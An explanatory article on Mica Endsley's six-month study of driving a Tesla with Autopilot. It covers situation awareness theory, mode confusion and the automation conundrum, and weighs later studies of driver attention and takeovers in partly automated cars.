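# Mica Endsley's study of driving a Tesla with Autopilot, and Endsley's views on partly automated driving

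## Why did Endsley expect partly automated cars to cause trouble for drivers?

A partly automated car steers and controls its own speed while the driver watches the road, ready to act at any moment. Tesla released its version, Autopilot, in October 2015. The engineer Mica Endsley drove a Tesla Model S for six months and published the results in 2017, the year after a driver died in Florida in a crash with Autopilot switched on. Endsley already had a theory of how automation affects the people who supervise it, which implied that drivers would supervise these cars badly and that their supervision would decline as the automation improved.

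Endsley's field is human factors, the study of how to fit equipment to human abilities and limits. According to the biography in the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report on how people work with AI systems, Endsley has led work on situation awareness and served as chief scientist of the US Air Force and president of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. Endsley chaired the committee that wrote the report, so where the report agrees with Endsley's theory, that agreement is not independent evidence for the theory.

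### Situation awareness

Situation awareness is knowing what is going on around you well enough to act on it. Endsley's 1988 definition, which the National Academies adopted, has three levels: perceiving what is in the environment, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next.

De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, illustrate all three with a parked sports car. A driver coming down the street sees that the car's front wheel points towards the road (perception). The turned wheel means the car might pull out (comprehension). If it does, the driver may have to brake (projection). A driver can fail at any of these points and brake late, by missing the wheel, by seeing it and thinking nothing of it, or by guessing that the car will move without working out how soon.

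Researchers can measure situation awareness with one of Endsley's methods, in which they freeze a simulator mid-task and ask the participant what was happening and what was about to happen. According to the National Academies, a later review by Endsley found 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted performance. That is a good deal of support for the basic idea, but the count leaves out any studies that looked for the link and did not find it.

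### What Autopilot did, and what it left to the driver

During the study, Autopilot had two main parts. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control held a chosen speed and slowed the car to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. Autosteer kept the car in its lane. When both were running, the driver could also use the turn signal to request a lane change.

This combination is Level 2 on the 0-to-5 scale published by the engineering body SAE International. A Level 1 system handles either steering or speed, and a Level 2 system handles both, but the driver still has to notice hazards and respond to them. Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues, in *Considering the Human Across Levels of Automation*, doubted that the label quite fitted Autosteer, because version 8 of Tesla's software required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and steer lightly. If a driver let go for too long, Autosteer disengaged after several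 warnings.

Seppelt and colleagues also checked the owner's manual for versions 7 and 8 to find out where each function worked. This depended on speed, the curve of the road, the quality of the lane markings, whether there was a car in front, and features such as tunnels, toll booths and intersections. The speed limits differed between functions and changed between versions. A driver who knows the route can anticipate a toll booth, but lane markings can fade out within seconds.

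A Level 2 driver has more to keep track of than an ordinary driver. Besides noticing things like the parked car with the turned wheel, the driver has to know whether Autosteer is on, whether it can handle this stretch of road, and what it is about to do. Endsley made the same point about pilots in the congressional testimony *Human Factors & Aviation Safety* (2019). Endsley thinks people need more information once automation takes over a task, whereas some engineers assume they need less.

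### How a driver falls out of the loop

A person who has stopped following a process that a machine controls is "out of the loop". They are slower to notice that something has gone wrong, and then slower to work out what it is. In 1995 Endsley and a colleague, Kiris, traced the problem to situation awareness, which is lower in people who oversee a task than in people who do it by hand. This has several causes, which reinforce one another.

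Drivers' vigilance drops early. People are bad at watching for rare events, and a car that steers competently for miles gives them little to watch for. According to *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, a paper on partly automated vehicles, thoughts wander when monitoring is easy, long and monotonous. In *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017) treat mind wandering as closely related to the out-of-the-loop problem. A driver whose mind is wandering may look straight at the sports car and still not notice the wheel.

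Long stretches of driving without trouble build trust in the system. Endsley's slides for a 2018 talk, *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*, list what trust depends on, including how reliable the system seems, how recently it failed, and how busy the person is with other things. Drivers should adjust their trust to the situation, relying on Autosteer on a clear motorway and doubting it at roadworks. To do that, they need to know whether the system is working, whether its data are good and whether it is within its limits. A driver who trusts the car too much stops checking these things, and so can't find out that the trust is misplaced.

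Even an alert, sceptical driver understands less of what is happening when the car does the steering. People become less engaged when they switch from doing a task to watching something else do it, and Endsley told Congress that their understanding then falls sharply. Endsley holds that this happens even when displays are good and people are vigilant, so it is the hardest part of the theory to design around, and telling drivers to pay attention has limited effect.

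Automation can also unintentionally remove feedback that people relied on. Endsley's example is aircraft in which electronic controls replaced mechanical ones. A driver supervising Autosteer may have only a small icon to show that it is on, instead of the feel of the road through the wheel. Weak feedback makes mode confusion more likely, meaning that the driver is mistaken about what state the automation is in. A driver who thinks Autosteer is still holding the lane after it has switched off may learn of the mistake only when the car drifts.

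Together, these factors make it much harder for the driver to respond when the sports car pulls out. By the time the driver looks up, works out what is moving and whether the Tesla has begun to brake, and takes over, most of the available time is gone.

Much of the evidence for this account came from aviation. Endsley cited a study that listed 26 accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots struggled to understand their automation. In another study, researchers recreated the conditions of one such accident, and 10 of 12 pilots made the same error as the original crew. The second study is stronger evidence, because a list of accidents leaves out the flights on which automation prevented one. Neither study shows how often drivers will fail, since drivers have far less training than pilots and often much less time to react.

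### The automation conundrum and the oversight model

Endsley argues that as designers add automation to a system and make it more reliable, the people overseeing it become less likely to know what they need to know and less able to take over. Endsley calls this general pattern the automation conundrum. In the wording that the National Academies reproduce, "more automation" can mean automating more functions, using automation for longer, giving it more authority, or letting it run through longer sequences of a task. A car has more automation in this sense if its automation starts working on city streets as well as motorways, or if its owner leaves Autopilot on for the whole commute.

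Earlier researchers had described similar problems. Lisanne Bainbridge wrote in 1983 about the "ironies of automation", including that people lose their manual skills when a machine takes over, but need those skills when it fails. The psychologist Christopher Wickens coined the term "lumberjack effect" for the finding that more automation improves results when everything works and worsens them when something fails. Endsley's version emphasizes reliability, with drivers becoming worse backups because the car works well.

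*From Here to Autonomy* (2017), Endsley's review of several decades of research, builds these findings into a model of how people oversee automation. The model centres on the overseer's situation awareness, which they need to intervene successfully. Situation awareness depends on how engaged the person is and where their attention goes, which trust and competing tasks partly determine. Reliable automation draws attention away, and automation that handles a whole task from start to finish lowers engagement. The model therefore predicts that takeovers will be worst in systems that do nearly everything, nearly always correctly, but still need a human for the rest.

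One place designers can intervene is the display. Endsley recommends making the automation's current mode and limits conspicuous, helping the driver through unexpected returns to manual control, and showing what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next. In the Tesla, for instance, the display would warn that the lane markings are getting too faint for Autosteer before it stops following them.

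The other is the division of work between person and machine, for which the model has three settings:

- The level of automation is how much of a given task the machine does. Keeping some of the task in human hands keeps the person engaged.
- Adaptive automation changes that share over time, for example by handing control back at intervals so that the person stays involved and in practice.
- Granularity of control is how detailed the person's instructions must be. Naming a destination takes less work than setting every speed and lane, but it may also leave the person knowing less about what the car is doing.

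The evidence suggests that these design measures reduce the conundrum but do not remove it. According to the National Academies, real-time displays explaining a system's behaviour compensate for a significant part of the out-of-the-loop problem. But the committee points out that these displays help only once the person is looking at them, and a driver who is out of the loop often is not. It also found that people have better situation awareness with intermediate levels of automation than with full automation, but the improvement is generally not enough.

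Jamieson and Skraaning, who study people running complex industrial processes, wrote that models of this kind had been of little use for predicting performance in twenty years of realistic simulator studies. They have also criticised the lumberjack effect after failing to find it in their own study. Endsley (2024) replied that the criticism is unsupported. Jamieson and Skraaning's null result may not apply to driving, since a control room is very different from a car.

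Experiments on driving itself challenge Endsley's theory more directly. De Winter and colleagues point to some in which automated driving improved situation awareness, which can happen when drivers have a reason to stay attentive. They suggest this is probably because a driver with less to do has more capacity to look around. The outcome then depends on whether the driver uses that capacity to watch the road or to look at a phone. Endsley's theory is in effect a prediction that drivers will turn to the phone, at least over months of ordinary use.

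### Does better automation make driving more dangerous?

Even if the conundrum is right and drivers do get worse at taking over as automation improves, the roads do not necessarily get more dangerous, because drivers also have to take over less often. The number of missed takeovers is the number of times the driver must step in, multiplied by the share of those times the driver fails to. If the automation becomes ten times as reliable, missed takeovers increase only if the driver becomes more than ten times as likely to miss one.

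The figures below are invented to illustrate this. Each version of the car is ten times as reliable as the one before and has a less capable supervisor.

| Invented version | Times the driver must take over, per million miles | Share the driver misses | Missed takeovers, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 |
| B | 100 | 2% | 2 |
| C | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| D | 1 | 50% | 0.5 |

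Between A and B, the driver becomes twenty times as likely to miss a takeover, and the total number of misses doubles even though the car is much more reliable. From B to C, and again from C to D, the driver becomes five times as likely to miss a takeover, and the total halves. The conundrum holds at every step, but the total rises and then falls. It must eventually fall because nobody can miss more than 100% of takeovers. The chance of a miss can rise to at most 1,000 times its level in version A, so any car more than 1,000 times as reliable as A will have fewer missed takeovers than A, even if the driver misses every one.

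The value of a version also depends on how well people drive without it. If the same driver made 1.5 comparable mistakes per million miles when driving manually, versions A, C and D would be better than manual driving and B would be worse.

Endsley's slides compare human drivers, who had about one crash per 491,641 miles in the United States in 2015, with self-driving test cars in California, whose makers reported each "disengagement", an occasion when the automation stopped driving. In 2017, Waymo's cars averaged 5,596 miles between disengagements and Mercedes-Benz's averaged 4.5. If every Waymo disengagement would have ended in a crash without a human at the wheel, that human could miss no more than about 1 in 88 before the car did worse than an ordinary driver. For the Mercedes, the limit would be about 1 in 109,000. Most disengagements would have ended harmlessly, so the real limits were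 looser, probably much looser. Still, these cars were far from safe enough to do without an attentive supervisor, and Endsley concluded that automation needs alert human drivers until it outperforms them.

The simple multiplication leaves out two things that support Endsley's worry. Engineers tend to fix common failures first, so the remaining ones are rarer and stranger. The National Academies note that people are most likely to miss rare, unexpected and inconspicuous events, so the share of missed takeovers could rise even if drivers stayed just as attentive. People also use automation more as it improves. That does no harm with version D, but version B is the most dangerous car in the table, and an owner impressed by how seldom it needs help would drive it more.

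## What did six months of driving a Tesla show?

Endsley, the only participant in the study, drove the Tesla on ordinary roads and kept a record of what happened. The study appeared in 2017 as *Autonomous driving systems* in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, and the word "preliminary" is in its subtitle. The findings below come from the article's abstract and later papers that describe it, so the figures are second-hand.

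### What Endsley recorded

The study was naturalistic, meaning that it looked at behaviour in ordinary use. Endsley noted problems with the automation as they came up and assessed the driver's situation awareness. The study also included ratings of workload, trust, usefulness and satisfaction, which Heikoop, de Winter and colleagues summarise in two-month blocks in *Acclimatizing to automation*.

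In *Group trust dynamics during a risky driving experience*, Momen, de Visser and colleagues (2023) describe the method as a think-aloud protocol with Endsley as both researcher and participant. In a think-aloud study, participants report their thoughts while they do a task, usually with a researcher prompting them. Endsley did the driving, the prompting and the analysis.

Endsley reported problems with driver training, learning how the system works, mode confusion, unexpected interactions between modes, and distraction. Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, also cite the study for drowsiness and the difficulty of handling unexpected failures. The theory predicted most of these problems. Endsley presented some other findings as new: the driver's situation awareness varied more, decisions became more complex, and the act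 of driving changed.

### Driving by separate commands

A person driving manually constantly makes small corrections to the wheel and pedals. With Autopilot on, the driver gives a command, waits, and later gives another. Endsley calls this "serial discrete control". Momen and colleagues list the commands for the car they used, a 2017 Model X. One pull on a stalk beside the steering wheel started Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, and two pulls started Autosteer as well. A hard bump of the stalk up or down changed the speed by 5 mph.

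This probably makes lapses of attention harder to notice. A manual driver who looks away for a few seconds starts to drift, which reminds them to look back. If Autosteer is holding the lane, the same glance has no visible effect, so the driver gets no sign that it went on too long. Autopilot also makes new mistakes possible. A driver who means to pull the stalk twice but pulls it only once has a car that controls its speed but does not steer.

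The decisions are more complex because the driver has to manage the automation as well as the traffic. A driver behind a slow lorry normally has to decide whether to overtake. With Autopilot on, they must also decide whether to request the lane change or make it by hand, whether Autosteer can follow the markings in the next lane, and, if they steer past the lorry themselves, when to switch Autosteer back on.

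To make these decisions well, the driver needs an accurate mental model of what the car can do and how it will respond. Endsley found problems with how drivers develop one. According to Momen and colleagues, Endsley attributed these problems partly to the car's lack of transparency, since a driver can't learn how a system behaves if it gives few signs of what it is doing. Software updates like the one that changed the speeds at which Autopilot worked make this worse, because they can make an owner's correct understanding outdated.

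### A mode confusion, step by step

The following example shows how a driver can lose track of what the car is doing. The speeds are invented, but the car's responses follow *Restricted Roads*, a page in an undated edition of Tesla's Model S owner's manual. No source ties the example to Endsley's own drives.

1. On a motorway, the driver sets a cruising speed of 65 mph and turns on Autosteer.
2. The car reaches a road with no centre divider and a limit of 40 mph. On roads like this, Autosteer allows at most 5 mph over the detected limit, so the car slows to 45. The set speed is still 65.
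3. A branch is lying at the edge of the lane, and the driver turns the wheel to avoid it. Steering by hand cancels Autosteer, and the Autosteer icon turns gray.
4. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control stays on. The 45 mph cap applied only while Autosteer was running, so the car now speeds up towards 65, unless there is a vehicle in front.

The driver can misread this in two ways. They may think that turning the wheel switched everything off, as pressing the brake would have done, and expect the car to slow down when it actually accelerates. Or they may think everything is still on, relax their grip after getting past the branch, and expect the car to keep to its lane when nobody is steering.

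Both mistakes are easy to make. Tesla describes Autosteer as building upon Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, so the driver turns on the two together and may well think of them as one system. Momen and colleagues' table of features lists force on the steering wheel, along with the brake and the stalk, as a way of "turning off autopilot", but omits that cruise control might stay on. Their car had later software, which may have behaved differently, but a driver who relied on that table in the car the manual describes would make the first mistake.

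A driver can also end up at step 3 by accident. When Autosteer does not detect hands on the wheel, it displays a message. In the manual, Tesla advises drivers to respond by tightening their grip without steering, because steering cancels Autosteer. A driver who responds a little too firmly may therefore turn Autosteer off while trying to keep it on.

Some other manufacturers avoided this problem. Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2025) report in *Design intent gets lost in translation* that, at the time of their study, Ford's and Nissan's systems kept lane centring on while the driver steered within the lane, but Tesla's and General Motors' did not. With the Ford and Nissan design, steering around the branch would not have cancelled lane centring, though a driver might then be less sure how much of the steering was their own.

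### What Endsley wanted the car to show

The article ends with guidelines for the driver's display and recommendations based on them. In the 2018 talk, Endsley used the Tesla as a test case for the display principles described earlier, such as making the current mode easy to notice.

In the branch example, a gray icon is a weak signal because it is small, appears while the driver is looking at the branch, and shows the state of Autosteer but not of cruise control. A display that followed Endsley's principles would alert the driver that they are now steering and that the car is still controlling its speed. It would also warn them before the car accelerated to 65 mph. That warning matters most, because a driver who knows the current mode could still forget a speed they set twenty minutes earlier on a different road.

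A distracted driver may miss even a good display. A sound would reach more of these drivers, but only if it were rare enough that they didn't learn to ignore it.

More recent tests suggest that Tesla has only partly dealt with these problems. *Assisted Driving 2025* (2025), from the European car safety programme Euro NCAP, gave Autopilot on the Model S 14.9 points out of 25 for how it shows the system's status and 1.0 out of 25 for "driving collaboration", which includes whether the system keeps assisting while the driver steers around an obstacle.

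### More aware, and more distracted

According to Heikoop and colleagues, Endsley's ratings of trust, usefulness and satisfaction with the car rose gradually between the first two months and the last two of the six-month study. Workload was low in the four months they give figures for, averaging about 1.3 in months 1–2 and 1.0 in months 3–4 on a scale from 0 to 5.

Endsley's workload may have fallen because practice made the same supervision easier, or because Endsley had begun to supervise less. The workload rating doesn't show which. Trust may likewise have risen because the car proved reliable or because Endsley grew complacent.

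Surprisingly, Endsley reported better situation awareness with the automation on. According to Heikoop and colleagues, controlling the car took less of Endsley's attention, which left more for traffic and road signs. Yet Endsley also reported losing attention. There are at least two ways these reports could both be true.

The first is that they describe different moments. Endsley found that situation awareness became more variable, and awareness that varies more can be higher on average but lower at its worst. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a manual driver always notices 8 out of every 10 things that matter. With Autopilot on, the same driver notices 9 out of 10 for nine-tenths of the trip, and 3 out of 10 for the remaining tenth, when their mind wanders. The average rises from 8 to 8.4, but if a car pulls out during the bad tenth, the driver is much less likely to see it than when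 driving manually. Safety depends on how aware the driver is when something goes wrong, which the average doesn't measure.

The other is that the two reports concern different things. A driver can know exactly where the surrounding traffic is and still be wrong about whether Autosteer is on. In the branch example, the driver has seen the hazard, understood it and steered around it correctly, but has lost track of the state of their own car.

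Drivers also may not direct their spare attention where it is most useful. Some of the Autopilot users Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed likewise said they saw more of the traffic around them. One spent much of the time looking at other drivers and counting how many were on their phones. That driver was watching the traffic but may not have been any quicker to brake.

There is some separate evidence, from other settings, that lower workload can improve awareness. In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024) had people operate unmanned vehicles on an inspection task, and situation awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose. However, in *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, Linkov and Vanžura (2021) cite research on semi-autonomous farm vehicles in which automating the steering made no difference to the driver's awareness.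 The explanation offered was that steering takes little attention anyway. If that is also true of an experienced driver on a motorway, Autosteer would not free up much attention, and the improvement Endsley felt would need another explanation.

### Was Endsley really more aware?

One possible explanation is that Endsley felt more aware without being so. Evidence for this comes from Endsley's 2020 meta-analysis, which combined the results of earlier studies to compare people's ratings of their own situation awareness with their scores on objective tests, such as the simulator freezes described earlier. According to Linkov and Vanžura, the two did not correlate. Endsley concluded that self-ratings measure how confident people are in their awareness, and that low awareness combined with high confidence may be especially dangerous.

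This is a problem for the Tesla study because Endsley's trust in the car rose over the six months, and a driver who trusts the car more may well feel more confident about their own awareness of the road. People who perform a task successfully may also rate their awareness highly even when it was poor, as Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a review of 14 earlier reviews. Almost every drive ends successfully, so drivers get little feedback that would correct their ratings.

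The meta-analysis has weaknesses. Moens and colleagues found no other evidence on the validity of self-ratings in the reviews they covered, and Endsley invented one of the objective tests that the self-ratings did not match. Some of the underlying studies found moderate correlations. Most found no significant correlation, but a small study can easily miss a real one. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, criticised a companion meta-analysis by Endsley for using statistical significance to select results, though they did not examine this one. Self-ratings may therefore be somewhat better than Endsley concluded, but they are still a poor basis for saying that Autopilot made a driver more aware.

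Endsley had few alternatives. Researchers can freeze a simulator to question the driver, but they can't do this on a public road. They can question someone who is driving, but Linkov and Vanžura warn that this might make driving less safe. It also requires a second person or a device to ask the questions.

### What one expert can and cannot show

An expert driver has advantages as an observer. If the car accelerates after the driver steers around a branch, many owners would conclude that it had malfunctioned. Someone who has studied mode confusion for decades would check which functions were still on, and could report that the car had worked as designed and the driver had misunderstood it. Endsley also knew her own thoughts as she drove, whereas a study that filmed Tesla drivers had to infer theirs from their behaviour, as Momen and colleagues point out. Six months is also long enough for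 trust to grow and for rare situations to come up, unlike a half-hour experiment.

Endsley's expertise also creates a problem, because she had published a theory that predicted mode confusion and distraction, then looked for them and found them. This is not a strong test of the theory, since another driver might have recorded something quite different over the same six months. Her report of improved awareness is better evidence of honest reporting, because the theory would not predict it, but it is also the finding that depends most on self-rating.

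Momen and colleagues also object that an experienced researcher might not see some part of the task as risky, and so might never ask about it, whereas new users talking to each other would bring it up. They think it is unnatural for people to prompt themselves for their thoughts while driving. Doing so may change how they drive, since a person who has to write down every lapse of attention has a reason to stay alert.

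The study can establish that a competent, well-informed person can become confused about Autopilot's mode. With only one driver, it can't show how many owners have this or the other problems, or how often they occur. Over six months a driver gains practice, the novelty wears off and the software may change, and without other drivers for comparison, the study can't show which of these affected the ratings.

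Endsley's reports of specific mistakes deserve more weight than the ratings, because a driver who believes Autosteer is on and then feels the car drift learns that they were wrong, however confident they were. The record of these mistakes is probably incomplete, since a driver who misjudges the mode on an empty, straight road may correct the error by chance without noticing it. The number of mode confusions Endsley noticed is therefore best treated as a minimum for her own driving.

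## Have studies of more drivers found the same?

Endsley's record shows that one well-informed driver can experience mode confusion, distraction and trouble with sudden failures. Later researchers have recorded groups of a dozen to several hundred people. They also saw mode confusion, and several saw drivers look away more with the automation on. It is much less clear whether this makes drivers miss real hazards, because the recordings contain very few hazards that surprised a driver.

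### Mode confusion

The clearest evidence comes from a study done at roughly the same time as Endsley's. In *Is partially automated driving, a bad idea?*, Banks, Eriksson and colleagues filmed 12 people as each drove a Tesla Model S for about 40 minutes on public roads in England, with a safety driver in the passenger seat. Four of the drivers were confused about which mode the car was in, with five instances in total.

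One driver wanted to see whether Autopilot would take a motorway exit, and kept both hands hovering near the wheel. A small steering input switched Autopilot off, but the driver didn't notice and carried on in manual mode with no hands on the wheel. When the car failed to take the exit, the driver took hold of the wheel and said "Don't worry, I had a handle on it". Another driver tried to start Autopilot with the stalk and let go of the wheel, then saw from the display that it had never started.

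*Modeling Driver-Automation Interaction* followed two Tesla drivers through 98 trips over three years. Its 2022 results show that even small steering movements and small changes of speed led Autopilot to switch off.

Five confusions in about eight hours is roughly one every hour and a half. Owners probably have fewer, since these drivers had only a brief introduction to the car and the researchers kept asking them to hand over control and take it back. But the count may have missed some confusions, because the cameras could only record what drivers said or did. Banks and colleagues therefore confirmed that mode confusion happens to drivers other than Endsley, but they didn't measure how often it happens to someone who has owned the car for a year.

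More recent evidence is indirect. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2025), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, studied 14 people who drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. If a driver ignored the car's reminders for long enough, the car slowed down and locked the driver out of Autosteer for the rest of the trip. This happened 16 times. After five of these lockouts, the driver tried to turn the system back on, in two cases within about two seconds, although the screen showed that it was unavailable. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these drivers may not have seen or understood the message. They could also have understood it and tried anyway.

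### What happens to attention over a month

Mueller and colleagues were mainly interested in drivers' attention. Their volunteers had never used partial automation and got about 90 minutes of training. Cameras then recorded their hands and eyes. The car's reminders to hold the wheel began with a silent message and a flashing blue light, and usually added a tone if the driver didn't respond.

The drivers drove 12,161 miles on Autopilot and set off 3,858 alerts, 98% of which ended at the silent first stage. The table shows Mueller and colleagues' estimates for the first and last weeks.

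| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Silent alerts per 1,000 Autopilot miles | 262 | 331 |
| Alerts that escalated, per 1,000 Autopilot miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Length of a silent alert | 3.45 s | 3.08 s |
| Time to put a hand back on the wheel, if both were off | 2.77 s | 2.81 s |
| Alerts that began with a hand already on the wheel | 80% | 43% |

The drivers learned how long they could ignore the car before it made a noise. They set off more silent alerts and let fewer of them escalate. By week 4, they also took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner after an alert ended. In the seconds around a silent alert, the share of time they spent looking off the road rose by 9 percentage points, and so did the share they spent on activities unrelated to driving.

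Mueller and colleagues conclude that people learned to respond faster. The silent alerts did get shorter, but drivers with both hands off the wheel were no quicker to put one back. The improvement may have come from people who already had a hand on the wheel and had learned to end the alert by nudging the wheel or turning one of its scroll buttons.

The last row of the table suggests a bigger change than the first. A driver with a light grip can set off an alert because the steering wheel sensor measures turning force, not touch, and most alerts in week 1 were set off this way. If we multiply the two rows, alerts that began with both hands off the wheel rose from about 50 to about 190 per 1,000 miles. These figures are rough because the cameras did not always show the driver's hands.

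The study has no comparison with manual driving, and it covers only about ten seconds before and after each alert. Drivers also differed a great deal, and one accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts.

Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021), in *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, compared where drivers looked before and after switching Autopilot off on a highway. None of the 290 cases was an emergency. Glances away from the road were longer with Autopilot on. The most common and longest were glances down or at the centre screen that had nothing to do with driving, and 22% of these lasted more than two seconds. Drivers did not make up for this with longer looks at the road.

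The glance data don't show that every Tesla owner stops paying attention, since a driver may choose an empty stretch of road to look at the screen. CleanTechnica (2021) disputed the claim in some headlines that the study showed this.

In *Visual attention and steering wheel control*, the same MIT researchers found that glances down and at the centre screen increased among 16 Tesla owners immediately after they switched Autopilot on, rather than gradually over the drive. So did hands-free driving. Endsley's theory strongly emphasises monotony, which takes time to affect drivers. An immediate change looks more like a decision to do something else, although these owners may have come to trust their cars months earlier.

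### The case that drivers stay vigilant

Two large studies from 2018 and 2019 reached more reassuring conclusions. Russell, Blanco and colleagues (2018) lent ten cars to 120 people for four weeks each in *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, a study for the US road safety regulator. The drivers covered 216,585 miles, including 70,384 with both steering and speed automated. They did other things at the wheel just as often with the automation off as with it on, and kept their eyes off the road for about as long. The lack of an increase is striking because they mostly used the automation on easier roads, where one might expect drivers to look away more anyway.

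Russell and colleagues also found no link between automation and danger. They recorded five minor crashes and 66 near-crashes, or about one event every 3,050 miles. At that rate, 70,384 miles would produce about 23 events. Chance alone could easily change a count that small by a quarter, so the study could have detected a large increase in risk but not a modest one.

The other study is *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, a 2019 MIT paper. The researchers reviewed 18,928 occasions when Autopilot was switched off and found what they called a "tricky situation" in 8,729 of them. Several people judged whether the driver had responded in time, discussing each case until they agreed, and concluded that the driver had done so every time.

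The researchers called this "functional vigilance". The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users* quotes their definition, which covers both detecting critical signals and choosing when to drive and when to supervise. For example, a driver who looks at a phone on an empty road and puts it down before the roadworks is functionally vigilant.

This helps reconcile the MIT results. According to a reader's summary on Slashdot's *MIT Study* page, which gives a slightly lower total, drivers anticipated about 91% of the tricky situations and acted before they developed. In *Visual attention and steering wheel control*, the owners' extra glances away continued until shortly before they switched Autopilot off. Drivers can look away more and still be ready for events they anticipate. Unexpected events, such as a car pulling out or lane markings suddenly ending, are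 the ones that matter for Endsley's theory.

The 2019 study was poorly suited to finding those cases because it started from occasions when Autopilot was switched off. That sample would include a driver who reacted late, but not one who missed a hazard altogether, if the car handled it or the other vehicle swerved.

Crashes are also too rare for their absence to mean much. The Slashdot summary gives 323,384 total miles, 34.8% of them on Autopilot, which makes about 112,500 Autopilot miles. At the national crash rate that Endsley quoted, ordinary drivers would average about 0.23 crashes over that distance. Even if Autopilot had made these drivers four times as likely to crash, they would have had a 40% chance of having no crashes.

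Edward Niedermeyer of The Drive objected mainly to the choice of drivers. MIT checked the driving and criminal records of its short-term participants and gave them more training than a buyer gets. It recruited long-term participants partly through owners' forums, where people may own Tesla shares or want the car to look good. Niedermeyer disclosed a dispute with Lex Fridman, who led the research, and the suggestion that owners pretended to drive safely is speculation. The point about recruitment still holds, and it applies to most research on Tesla owners, including the glance studies. People who know they are on camera also seem more likely to hide distraction than to exaggerate it.

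According to The Drive, the MIT researchers said that drivers may have stayed vigilant partly because Autopilot was imperfect and they had learned where it failed. If so, the result fits the automation conundrum well. Drivers were good supervisors of a system that often needed their help, but that is weak evidence of how they would supervise a better one.

The federal study is harder to dismiss because it compared driving with and without automation and found no difference. But only two of its ten cars were Teslas, and all the drivers were new to their car. Some of the other systems may not have steered well enough for drivers to feel they could look away. Endsley's finding on distraction therefore holds for some Tesla drivers, but only in the sense that they look at the road less. Nobody has shown that this makes them respond worse to a surprise.

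### Taking over

In the largest recent study of takeovers, *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in many makes of car. They excluded planned manoeuvres such as turns and stops at red lights, which left 6,206 to analyse. In about two-thirds of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver had begun to act before the automation switched off.

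The danger often increased just after drivers took over. Wang and Zhou measured time-to-collision, which is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 78.5% of the 2,031 cases where the car was closing on the vehicle ahead at takeover, time-to-collision fell lower in the next five seconds than it had in the previous five. When drivers braked, the average time-to-collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after takeover.

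Much of this is due to physics, not poor driving. Suppose the gap is 30 metres and is closing at 10 metres per second, so time-to-collision is 3 seconds. It starts to rise only when the car is slowing, relative to the one ahead, at a rate greater than the square of the closing speed divided by the gap. In this example, that rate is 100/30, or about 3.3 metres per second squared, which is firm braking. Until the brakes reach that level, time-to-collision keeps falling, however alert the driver is. Without matching emergencies from manual driving, the 78.5% can't show that automation made these drivers slower.

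One of Wang and Zhou's results suggests that drivers were paying attention. They fitted a model to the way people braked after taking over, then used it to estimate how a person would have driven just before. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing on the vehicle ahead faster than a person would have, according to the model. This comparison made their predictions only slightly more accurate. But the result agrees with interview research by Nordhoff, cited by Wang and Zhou, in which drivers said they took over because they thought the car was no longer responding properly.

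Almost all of this evidence concerns takeovers that the driver started. Endsley's concern is drivers who haven't noticed anything wrong, and Tesla data contain few such cases. Consumer Watchdog's *Tesla Autopilot Most Often Used For Highway-Speed Driving, MIT Researchers Say* reports that the car started only about 100 (0.5%) of the nearly 20,000 disengagements in an MIT study.

Better evidence on these comes from Cadillac's Super Cruise, which lets drivers take both hands off the wheel. *Driver response and recovery following automation initiated disengagement in real-world hands-free driving* (Gershon, Mehler and Reimer, 2023) covers 14 people, each recorded for a month, and 265 occasions when the system switched itself off. Drivers took over in 2.4 seconds if their hands were off the wheel, and in 1.8 seconds if at least one hand was on it. At 65 mph, a car travels about 17 metres in the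 extra 0.6 seconds.

More worryingly, the median share of glances that went to the road fell from 91% to 69% after the system switched off, and more went to the instrument panel. Drivers' attention took 6.1 seconds on average to begin returning to the road, and a car at 65 mph travels nearly 180 metres in that time. Gershon and colleagues think the drivers may have been trying to find out why the system had disengaged or what state it was in. Uncertainty about the mode can thus take a driver's eyes off the road at a bad moment, which supports Endsley's case for displays that make the mode obvious. The delay might be shorter or longer in a Tesla.

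Russell and colleagues reported a much quicker response. Drivers with both hands off the wheel took 0.94 seconds on average to react when the car prompted them to put a hand back on. The slow responses came from people who were deliberately testing the system, often while explaining it to a passenger. However, reacting to a prompt while the car is still steering is easier than reacting when the car has stopped steering.

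Endsley's finding that her workload fell has been tested less. Heikoop and colleagues' own experiment had nine drivers, too few to show whether workload usually falls with months of practice. In interviews, some owners describe long drives with newer Tesla software as less draining, but they did not rate their workload on a scale.

### Cabin cameras and newer software

Tesla's steering-wheel check was a poor test of attention in these studies. Drivers in Mueller and colleagues' study ended 3% of alerts by moving the wheel with a knee or another body part, and many alerts went to people who already had a hand in the right place. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) reports that the 103 Tesla users whom Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed also described the check as easy to get around or misunderstand.

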